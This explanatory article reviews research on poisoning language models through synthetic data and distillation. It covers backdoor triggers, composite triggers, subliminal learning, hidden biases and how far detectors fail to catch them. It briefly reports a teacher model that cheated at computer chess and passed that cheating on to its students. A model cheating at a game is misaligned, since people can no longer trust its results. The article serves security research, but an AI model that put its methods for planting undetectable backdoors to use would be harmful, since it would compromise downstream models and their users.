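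The attack also raised infection rates for the backdoors, from at most 0.45% to 21.97–66.65%. But it often weakened the backdoor in the generator. For the four methods that had worked well on negative responses, the attack success rate fell from 95.5–100% to 18.5–64%. On refusals, the success rate of the same four methods fell from at least 96.5% to 27.5–58.29%.

Compliance with harmful requests stayed between about 85% and 93%. This is weaker evidence that the backdoor survived, because the comparison includes no clean model. Pretrained Llama 3 has not been trained to refuse requests, so it may comply with many harmful ones whether or not they contain a trigger.

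Liang and colleagues recovered most of the lost strength by mixing the two approaches, using half of the poisoned examples in the ordinary way and hiding the payload in the other half. The attack success rate on negative responses and refusals rose to between 69.5% and 100%, and infection rates stayed between 24.82% and 78.72%. In presenting the work, they still describe a trade-off between poisoning a model and making the poison spread. For example, disguising the payload about the politician raised the attack success rate in the generator from 26.82% to 78.04% but cut the infection rate from 72.44% to 22.98%.

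### How easily could someone spot the payload?

High infection rates make the attack visible. Even at 22.98%, someone who reads ten randomly chosen answers has about a 93% chance of seeing the payload at least once. They might overlook a smooth product recommendation, but a remark about a politician in a letter to an estate agent, one of the paper's examples, would look odd. A patient attacker might prefer a much lower rate, since 1% would still put the payload in 500 of the firm's 50,000 answers.

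Liang and colleagues tested a detector that checks the generator's training examples for jumps in perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict. Perplexity tends to jump when an unrelated sentence interrupts an answer. The detector caught 87.2% of poisoned examples when the payload was at a random point, but only 45.6% when the attacker searched for a suitable place and 29.2% when the attacker also added connecting text. In each case, it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

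These error rates would make the detector hard to use in practice. In a set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, it would flag about 29 of the best-hidden poisoned examples along with 666 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. The paper's precision figure for this case, 68.24%, is much higher because it is calculated for equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A stricter version reduced the false alarm rate to 4.8% but caught only 11.6% of these poisoned examples.

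The detector was also designed for the generator's developer, to check training data before the attack has taken effect. The firm in the running example sees only the generated answers, and the generator may have learned to introduce the payload more smoothly or more clumsily than the attacker did.

### Does the next model have a working backdoor?

The infection rate measures whether the payload is present in the data, not whether a downstream model will act on it. This distinction matters most for backdoors. An ordinary poisoned example has the trigger in the question and the target behaviour in the answer. To hide a backdoor in an unrelated answer, Liang and colleagues first turn the poisoned question and its response into a passage of plain text. The victim's data may then contain a description of the behaviour in an answer about something else. A model trained on this could learn to repeat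 the description without learning to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears.

Some infected answers contradict their payload. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the generator gives the wrong value for the mathematical constant, then immediately adds that the number belongs to a different constant. The answer counts as infected because it contains the attacker's sentence, but a student model could learn the correction from it.

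Liang and colleagues state in their abstract that their method, the Virus Infection Attack, raises attack success on downstream models to levels comparable to those on the poisoned generator. Their evidence is a plot in an appendix showing attack success over five generations of models, each trained on synthetic data from the one before. With ordinary poisoning, success dropped sharply after the first model, which had trained directly on the poisoned data, but with the Virus Infection Attack it remained stable and sometimes rose.

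This is evidence that some payloads continue to spread, but it doesn't establish how well each backdoor works in a victim's model. The appendix has no table of downstream rates, and its discussion doesn't separate backdoors from other kinds of poisoning. A stable rate could also mean that a backdoor weakened by the attack stays weak. Liang and colleagues say in a footnote that high downstream success is not guaranteed for the mixed version, the one that kept the generator's backdoor strong.

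The claim is more convincing for opinions and false facts than for backdoors. A student that repeatedly sees the same sentence about a politician can learn to write it, which is the attacker's goal. A backdoor is more complicated because the student must behave one way with the trigger and another way without it. To test this, researchers would need to report each downstream model's attack success rate and false trigger rate, and the results for a clean student.

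### A visible bias can spread from very little poison

By the prompt-distribution argument, ordinary poisoning should also succeed when the victim asks many questions about the subject the attacker has chosen. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. Their attacker is a contractor who contributes examples to a teacher model's fine-tuning data. The attacker doesn't know the design of the teacher or the student and can't interfere with distillation, but has a small sample of the kinds of questions the student's developer will use.

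In the main experiment, the teacher was a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family, and the student was a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. An attacker who wanted product-review summaries to advertise an invented company contributed 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples (0.25%), all with such advertisements. The teacher then advertised the company in 69.4% of its review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9%. Neither model advertised it in any other task tested, including summaries of films and articles.

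The formula helps explain why 25 examples were enough. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts, 500 of which asked for product-review summaries. If the teacher inserted an advertisement in 69.4% of those summaries, it turned the attacker's 25 examples into about 347 in the student's training data. The target task accounted for 10% of prompts here, compared with 0.09% for the topic in Liang and colleagues' data.

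Chaudhari and colleagues also tried to spread the advertisements to as many tasks as possible, using 50 poisoned examples. The table compares the two attacks.

| Attack | Tasks tested | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task (25 examples) | Product-review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| One task (25 examples) | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Many tasks (50 examples) | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
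| Many tasks (50 examples) | Tasks neither model had trained on | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The paper describes the increase from teacher to student as amplification. For the review summaries, the difference of 7.5 percentage points is similar in size to the variation between runs, which was 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But the student also showed more bias than the teacher in every combination of Gemma and Qwen models tested, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

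The increase on unfamiliar tasks is much larger, plausibly because advertisements appeared in only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples but in roughly 70% of the student's. The student would have learned to add an advertisement as a normal part of answering almost any question.

The bias also spread between model families. When a Gemma teacher trained a Qwen student, the rate on product-review summaries rose from 55.6% to 74.6%. Other tests replaced the advertisements with a phishing link, a preference for meat dishes or insecure programming habits. Students inherited all of these, with rates from 72.4% to 92.2% in the targeted phishing test and the tests of meat suggestions and insecure code. Training students to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text raised the rate on the target task only slightly.

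These results are compatible with those of Mansurov and colleagues, whose student models failed to learn a refusal that appeared only after an unusual trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues' students saw hundreds or thousands of answers that openly showed the behaviour. In the attack on many tasks, the model advertises without a trigger, so the attack is not a backdoor. The attack on one task is closer to a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, but ordinary users set it off all the time, and a tester can find it by asking for a few review summaries.

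A general quality check may still miss the poisoning. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test stayed about the same. The poisoned examples had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign ones, so a filter for unusual text would have been more likely to remove the benign examples. Detectors for toxic language and social prejudice also found little, because a friendly product recommendation is neither toxic nor prejudiced. When Chaudhari and colleagues asked another language model to rate the examples for bias, it gave the poisoned summaries scores that were indistinguishable from those for clean text.

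One proposed defense is to give the reviewing model rules for each task, such as one that forbids a review summary from recommending another product. A rule like this would let the firm reject an unwanted advertisement without knowing which company the attacker wanted to promote. It would work less well on open-ended questions, where the customer may have asked for a product recommendation.

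## What changes when the student sees the teacher's probabilities, or the attacker influences the prompts?

Either change makes a backdoor far more likely to reach the student. The low transfer rates in the previous section came from students trained only on their teachers' text, generated from prompts that seldom contained the trigger. Logit distillation also gives the student the teacher's probabilities, which can reveal a tendency toward the backdoor behaviour even when that behaviour almost never appears in the text. An attacker who influences the prompts can make the teacher produce the behaviour in the text itself.

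### A tendency that never shows in the text

In sequence distillation, the student learns only from the token *w* that the teacher wrote at each position, and its error is −log *p*(*w*), where *p* is the student's own probability. In logit distillation, the error compares the two models across the whole vocabulary:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*. *D* is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly, so a student that minimises *D* learns the teacher's unlikely choices as well as the likely ones.

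Suppose an attacker trains a teacher to reply in French whenever a question contains three particular words. An answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning in French if the question contains none of the words, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it contains any one of them. If the victim asks 1,000 questions that each contain one of the words, the teacher will write about one French answer, which a reader could easily miss. In logit distillation, however, the student sees the raised probability on all 1,000 questions, so it can learn that each word multiplies the odds of French by about 100. If these effects combine when all three words appear, the odds rise a millionfold, to 10 to 1 in favour of French. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a student could learn a behaviour it has hardly ever seen.

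Enough sampled text would carry the same information, because a word's frequency across many answers reveals its probability. But that would take far more answers than the few thousand used in many of these experiments.

### A trigger made of common words

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* first tested whether six published backdoors survive logit distillation. Each made a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. The researchers distilled the poisoned models into clean Llama 2 students using Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. No student complied with more than 5.7% of triggered requests, and in three of the six cases the trigger did not raise the student's compliance rate. According to the paper, this is because the trigger words hardly ever occur in Alpaca, so the teacher's probabilities contained no sign of the backdoor.

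Five of the six teachers complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so they had little to pass on and were weak tests. The sixth is better evidence because it complied with 93.3%. Its student complied with 2.0%.

The researchers then designed a composite trigger of three words that are each common in the victim's data but rarely occur together. In Alpaca, each word appeared roughly 3,800 to 5,400 times, but all three appeared together in only 128 cases. The attacker trains the teacher to misbehave when all three are present, and removes the words from the teacher's clean training examples so that it doesn't learn from them that one of the words alone is harmless.

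This attacker has to predict both that the victim will use logit distillation and which words the victim's prompts will contain. The paper argues that both guesses are reasonable, because many developers use the same few public datasets, and a model that specialises in mathematics or programming narrows the choice further. The table shows results for an attacker who expected Alpaca when the victim used either Alpaca or another dataset. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 3 billion. The "clean teacher" column gives the rate without a trigger for a student whose teacher was not poisoned.

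| Victim's data | Harmful compliance, trigger | No trigger | Clean teacher | French replies, trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (correct guess) | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Programming tasks | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9% | 50.2% | 1.9% |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20% | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The paper concludes that the backdoor usually transfers even when the guess is wrong. That is fair for French replies, especially on programming tasks, where the chosen words are also common, but less convincing for harmful requests. On programming tasks and ChatGPT conversations, the triggered student was no more compliant than an ordinary student of a clean teacher. The student did comply more often with the trigger than without it, but only because the attacker had also trained the teacher to refuse more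 often than usual, and the trigger in effect cancelled that extra caution.

An attacker who can only guess which dataset will be used can draw trigger words from several. With words from Alpaca, the ChatGPT conversations and the programming tasks, harmful compliance reached 59.9% on the conversations and 36.9% on the programming tasks, but fell to 16.9% on Alpaca. The paper's headline figure of about 60% comes from the 59.9% result. To measure it, the researchers inserted every candidate word, up to nine, into each request. An attacker who types the requests could do this, but ordinary users would be unlikely to set off the trigger by accident.

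Another experiment supports the explanation that single words carry the backdoor. The researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the three trigger words, then gradually put them back. The student's backdoor grew stronger as they restored more examples, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words.

The outcome also depended on choices that the attacker can't see. The success rate of the same harmful backdoor ranged from 11.0% to 78.9%, depending on the student's training settings. The settings that produced the highest rate also cut the student's score on a general knowledge test from about 60% to 38%, so a developer would probably have rejected that model. When the researchers repeated the attack with Qwen models, the student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. Any routine safety test would catch a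 model that complied so often without the trigger.

### The same backdoor through text and through probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping the backdoor the same and changing only how the student learned. Their teachers refused any request that contained the trigger. Some students trained on the text of the teachers' answers, and others on the teachers' probabilities. Both methods were tested with ordinary instructions and with lists of numbers that the teacher had to continue. The researchers built a composite trigger, as in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, from words common in their own distillation data, and also tried one rare word and two arbitrary numbers.

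The table gives the average share of triggered requests that four student models refused. The last column gives the average gain on GPQA, the science test, when the teachers had trained on its questions instead of on a backdoor.

| What the student learned from | Refusals, composite trigger | Refusals, all four triggers | GPQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 0.75% | 2.19% | – |
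| Text, ordinary instructions | 1.12% | 1.31% | 4.8 points |
| Probabilities, ordinary instructions | 57.5% | 31.03% | 4.8 points |
| Text, number lists | 1.12% | 2.12% | 3.2 points |
| Probabilities, number lists | 5.0% | 9.91% | 1.9 points |

On average, knowledge of the test transferred through all four channels, and probabilities conveyed it no better than text. The backdoor transferred strongly only through probabilities on ordinary instructions, where the rate for the composite trigger ranged from 19% to 85.5% depending on the student.

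Mansurov and colleagues propose that a backdoor leaves little trace where its trigger is absent, and this explanation fits the results for the composite trigger well. The trigger's component words are common in ordinary instructions, so the teacher's probabilities on those instructions can reveal a tendency to refuse. The number lists contain none of those words, and the backdoor barely transferred through them even when the students saw the probabilities.

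The evidence that students can pick up test knowledge from number lists is weaker. The GPQA version that Mansurov and colleagues used has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. With number lists as text, their smallest student gained 3.5 points from a teacher that had trained on the test and 2.0 points from one that had not, a difference of three questions in a single run. The result was clearer on a second test, where the same student, again using number lists, scored 56.3% with the teacher that had trained on the test and 47.4% with the one that had not.

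The results for the rare triggers are harder to explain. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary instructions refused about 22% of requests containing the rare word or the numbers, although such triggers should leave almost no trace in the data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* had found rates below 6% for its older backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues don't discuss the difference because they describe the earlier test as sequence distillation, when it was logit distillation. Their teachers had stronger backdoors, which may explain part of the difference. An assistant may also learn to refuse more easily than it learns to comply with harmful requests.

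Alternatively, the students may have learned to refuse any request that contained something odd. One student declined to write a database query because the trigger was not valid syntax. Mansurov and colleagues compared requests with and without the trigger but did not try other strange strings, so they can't tell a backdoor from a general tendency to refuse strange input.

They also found that the usual scoring method can hide the transfer, because it counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence the attacker chose. By that measure every student scored 0.0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests, because the students refused in different words, sometimes by replying that they did not understand the question.

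The text-trained students also changed somewhat. On triggered requests, one Gemma student's typical probability for each token of the attacker's sentence rose from about 4% before distillation to 25% after training on text and 56% after training on probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues did not report these students' figures for untriggered requests, so the increase may be unrelated to the trigger. Still, it is a reason not to assume that training on text always prevents a backdoor from passing to the student.

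### Does the student respond to the trigger or to anything odd?

Sumit and colleagues tested this by adding six unrelated strings of the same length as the trigger. They poisoned teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to give a fixed refusal whenever a rare trigger string appeared, then distilled each into a smaller student model from the same family. Of the 3,000 prompts they used, 150 contained the trigger. In this experiment, the students learned from both their teachers' text and probabilities.

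They define selectivity as

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

where *A* is the share of inputs with the real trigger that the model refuses and *C*ⱼ is the share it refuses with the *j*th unrelated string. A model that refuses only the real trigger scores 1. A model that refuses all odd strings equally scores 0, as does one that refuses none.

When the trigger appeared at a random point in the instruction, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of inputs with the trigger and 51% with the other strings, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03. The students became slightly more likely to refuse odd inputs but did not learn the backdoor.

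When the trigger always came at the end, the result was reversed. The Qwen teachers refused 99.5% of inputs with the trigger, but also 99% of those with any other string, so their selectivity was close to zero. Their students refused 95% of inputs with the trigger and 44% of those with another string, a selectivity of 0.51. The students had a more precise backdoor than their teachers, which the attack success rate alone would not have shown.

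To find out how much the teacher had contributed, Sumit and colleagues then trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the 2,850 ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The table shows selectivity, averaged over three teachers or students.

| Family | Position of trigger | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
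|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | End | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | End | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Qwen student, the smallest at 500 million parameters, needed the teacher. With the trigger at random positions, only students with a teacher learned the backdoor to any useful degree. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can learn a trigger in a fixed position without help because the signal is consistent, whereas a trigger that moves around appears in 150 different contexts.

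The teacher helped mainly through its text rather than its probabilities. When the trigger was at the end of the input, Qwen students refused about 10% of inputs without a teacher, 62% when trained only on the teacher's text, and 95% when they also had its probabilities. The 150 triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher's text, so the increase from 10% to 62% must have come from the teacher's answers to the other 2,850 prompts.

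When none of the prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family, which suggests that those ordinary answers did not contain the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues think a student finds text from a related model easier to imitate than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn from the few poisoned examples. They did not test this by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

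The number of triggered prompts also mattered. For the Qwen student, 60 were too few and 150 were enough, while going from 150 to 300 barely increased selectivity. The dataset always had 3,000 prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the count or the share was decisive.

### Who is to blame, the generator or the prompt source?

Sumit and colleagues' results confirm that a backdoored student does not prove that its teacher was poisoned. In two of the three families, 150 question-and-answer pairs of the kind a conventional poisoner would write were nearly as effective as a poisoned teacher, and vetting the teacher would not have stopped an attacker who used them.

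The generator may still be poisoned even though a student can learn from the examples alone, because someone or something had to produce the 150 refusals. If the developer collected only prompts and had the generator answer them, a clean generator would have answered normally, so the attack needed both the triggered prompts and a poisoned generator. The developer can check by sending the same prompts to the generator again. If it refuses them, it is probably poisoned. If it answers them, someone may have written or altered the pairs elsewhere, although the operator of a hosted generator could also have replaced the model in the meantime.

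Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of an instruction also responded to it in the middle, in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases. Their students, which had only seen it at the end, responded to it in the middle in 10% to 14% of cases. The students' backdoors therefore mostly matched the trigger position in their own training data. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would wrongly conclude that these students were much safer than their teachers.

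A composite trigger needs no contribution from the prompt source. If a student trained by logit distillation has a backdoor but the developer's data contain no sign of the target behaviour, there is more reason to suspect the teacher.

In image classification, an attacker can even plant a backdoor through a clean teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) slightly altered pictures of deer until a clean teacher classified them as frogs. They then added a small white square and kept the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs, though a person would still see deer. The student learned to associate the square with frogs, while the teacher remained unaffected. The attacker must be able to test pictures on the teacher, or at least know its predictions. The main experiments poisoned every picture in the source class, but Ma and colleagues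 report that the attack also remained effective at a poisoning rate of 10%.

### When the teacher scores the student's own answers

In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in that answer. A backdoor in the teacher can still transfer to the student, even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote and a clean student would not write the attacker's target behaviour. If the prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's probabilities will favour that behaviour at each step, and training will push the student towards it.

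To compare this method with older ones, Fu and colleagues used a teacher that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and about 190 of 9,600 prompts (2%) contained the trigger.

| Method | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
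| Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | 89.2% | 15.8% |

Once the prompts contained the trigger, text transferred the backdoor almost as well as ordinary logit distillation, and the difference of 5 percentage points is smaller than the variation between runs. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, where the prompts were clean, the composite trigger produced rates of 1.12% through text and 57.5% through probabilities. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, but together they suggest that probabilities matter most when the victim's prompts don't bring out the behaviour.

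Fu and colleagues tested whether the teacher's probabilities transmit the backdoor in on-policy distillation. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger and replaced the teacher's two sets of probabilities with a single set halfway between them, which removed any difference the trigger made. The gap between the student's triggered and untriggered behaviour nearly disappeared. In another test, they deleted every harmful answer the student wrote and trained it on the rest, but the backdoor still transferred to the student. A developer who screens only the student's answers would therefore miss it.

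*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies a victim who uses this method to make a model safer. The teacher refuses harmful requests more reliably than the student, unless the trigger is present. After training on about 1,000 clean prompts and 3% as many triggered prompts, a 3-billion-parameter student complied with around 67% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests without the trigger, a lower rate than before distillation, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

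With longer training, far fewer triggered prompts were enough. With 10 triggered prompts, the same student's attack success rate was near zero after eight passes through the data but reached 67% after 16. The student generates a new answer on each pass, so 10 prompts gave it 160 rounds of feedback over 16 passes, which makes the 10 prompts hard to compare with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Luo and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the method giving direct feedback only on tokens that are already likely under the student, which at first seldom include those most likely under the backdoored teacher. When a larger teacher trained a smaller student, 10 triggered prompts had almost no effect even after 16 passes.

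Fu and colleagues' defence replaces unusual words in a prompt with synonyms, then compares the teacher's probabilities for the original and reworded prompts. If they differ too much, the student learns from the probabilities for the reworded prompt. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. It relies on the trigger being unusual, so it would probably fail to catch a composite trigger made of common words.

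### What each attacker needs

The attackers in the three main studies all control the teacher's training, but need different things from the victim.

| Study | Attacker also controls | Attacker has to anticipate | Victim's method | Target behaviour | Largest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pay Attention to the Triggers* | Nothing | Common words in the victim's prompts, and the use of probabilities | Logit distillation on clean prompts | Harmful compliance or French replies | 8 billion parameters |
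| Mansurov and colleagues | Nothing | The same, for the composite trigger | Text or probabilities, on clean prompts | Refusal | 4 billion |
| Sumit and colleagues | 5% of the prompts | That the developer will keep those prompts | Text and probabilities together | Refusal | 4 billion |

The firm that buys 50,000 answers from a hosted service gets only text, and Mansurov and colleagues found that composite triggers hardly transfer through text alone. The firm would be more vulnerable if it downloaded a generator and used its probabilities to get more out of each answer. The generator's publisher wouldn't need to know the firm's exact questions, because it could build the trigger from words such as "order" and "delivery", which are likely to appear in any shop's customer messages.

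Influence over the prompts is a threat in either case, but it leaves visible evidence. In Sumit and colleagues' data, one answer in 20 was an unexplained refusal, so someone who read 20 random pairs would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. The 300 questions that the accomplice sends through the firm's contact form would be harder to notice, because they would make up only 0.6% of the data. Sumit and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor still works when the share is that small.

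Refusals and French replies are convenient targets for research because they do no harm, but they may make the attack look easier than it is. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, when the attacker guessed the dataset correctly, the French backdoor reached 62.8% and the harmful one 23.9%. Most of the models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The largest pair in any of these experiments was Fu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student. A backdoor for harmful compliance also passed to that student when the attacker had put the trigger in some of the prompts.

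## Can synthetic data carry an attack that inspection does not reveal?

Synthetic data can give a model a hidden preference even when no single example looks suspicious. Most of the attacks described so far leave something a careful reader can find, such as an unexplained refusal or an advertisement in a review summary. In subliminal learning, however, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that has no visible connection to the trait. Most of the evidence concerns unconditional preferences, which a model shows whenever the subject comes up, and only a few experiments have produced a true backdoor this way.

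### Learning to love owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student developed the same preference. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but it largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model.

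Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 number lists per animal in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, and a Llama student with 8 billion parameters named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time. They also note that when Cloud and colleagues had other models examine the number lists for signs of the trait, none could identify it.

### How can numbers carry a preference?

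Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to these activations. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts a teacher's activations in much the same way as a steering vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's number lists learns a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The theory also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Of 16 animals tested on a Qwen model, four had steering vectors that never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

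This would explain why the base model matters. A push towards cats has a sensible effect on conversations about pets, but its effect on lists of numbers is arbitrary and differs between models. Learning to reproduce the numbers therefore recreates the push only in a student with nearly the same internal structure as the teacher.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is arbitrary by adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened the link if it depended on meaning (a cat lover might write more nines because cats have nine lives). But they disagree with Blank and colleagues on another point. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students learned a steering vector only if the researchers had applied one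 to the teacher, not if they had just given the teacher an instruction.

Schrodi and colleagues looked at where in the data the signal lies. Teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next token at most positions, but different ones at a few. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that excluding these "divergence tokens" from training removes most of the effect.

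### What does the attacker have to know?

An attacker who relies on subliminal learning doesn't need to predict the victim's questions, but does need to know or guess which base model the victim will fine-tune. Someone who publishes a generator built on a popular open model can feasibly guess this, since many developers will fine-tune the same model. If a hosted service generates data with a secret model, that model won't match the customer's base model unless the customer fine-tunes it through the same service.

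Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's preference can pass to a student without a shared base model, but that sharing one makes a large difference. They trained many small students on number lists and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they were Pythia models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, a different model family, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

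Tang and colleagues also found that the signal is not always well hidden. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5–36% in larger OLMo models. A victim with clean lists for comparison might therefore notice that some numbers were too common, even though each list looked normal.

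The victim's training method also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all the weights of a small model. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of generated examples. The firm's 50,000 answers would be enough by that standard, but only if its base model matched the generator's.

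### Can a true backdoor pass through unrelated data?

Backdoors barely passed through number lists in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues described earlier. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a student with the same base model trained on about 90,000 of these continuations, which contained no names and no French.

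On average, three such students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and on none of the prompts with a male name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher hadn't seen in training. This is a true backdoor, and a reader could not have found it in the data, because the data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher and trained only certain parts of the model, which they acknowledge is not standard practice. A student that learned from the text alone needed 4.5 million number lists. It first answered a triggered prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of doing so peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The firm's 50,000 answers are about 1% of the 4.5 million lists.

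Unconditional behaviour transferred more easily, even when it was harmful. In the same paper, a teacher that cheated at computer chess wrote 100,000 number lists. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Social bias in neutral stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tried to pass on social stereotypes through more realistic data. They weakened a teacher's safety training, told it to assume that a stereotype was true, and had it write stories and code. A keyword filter and a language model then removed anything that referred, even indirectly, to the stereotyped group.

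They tested the students with questions that can't be answered from the supplied context, such as who committed a crime when nothing identifies the culprit. The right answer is "unknown", and a model's bias score rises if it tends to choose the stereotyped group instead. Training on the stories raised the average score by 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively.

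These biases are unconditional, so they are not backdoors. The figures may also overstate the stereotype's effect, because each is the highest value reached during training and is compared with the original model. A better comparison would have been a student trained on stories from the same weakened teacher but without the stereotype, since that teacher's writing alone might make a student more biased.

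### A preference that crosses model families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) largely overcame the need for the teacher and student to share a base model. The researchers used a teacher model with a hidden bias in favor of a country, religion or politician to write very short answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca. They then removed every answer that a keyword list or a language model flagged as referring to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

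They fine-tuned four models on the data and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often the models named the attacker's target when the teacher was Gemma 3. Models trained on data from a teacher without the preference named the target at most 2% of the time.

| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
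| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |

The average was 51%. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was 37%, and the attack failed completely for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin. The preference also transferred to Llama and Qwen models. It still transferred when each teacher supplied half of the answers, but the effect was weaker.

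An attacker can't count on the attack working for a particular target. In a test with 30 public figures, the share of answers naming the target rose by more than 10 percentage points for only six figures in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and for ten in a 27-billion-parameter one.

The poisoned models also lost some general ability, so the attack was not entirely hidden. After training on Gemma's poisoned answers, GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers. The losses were smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. A developer might blame the drop on the very short answers, since training on clean answers that short also lowers scores.

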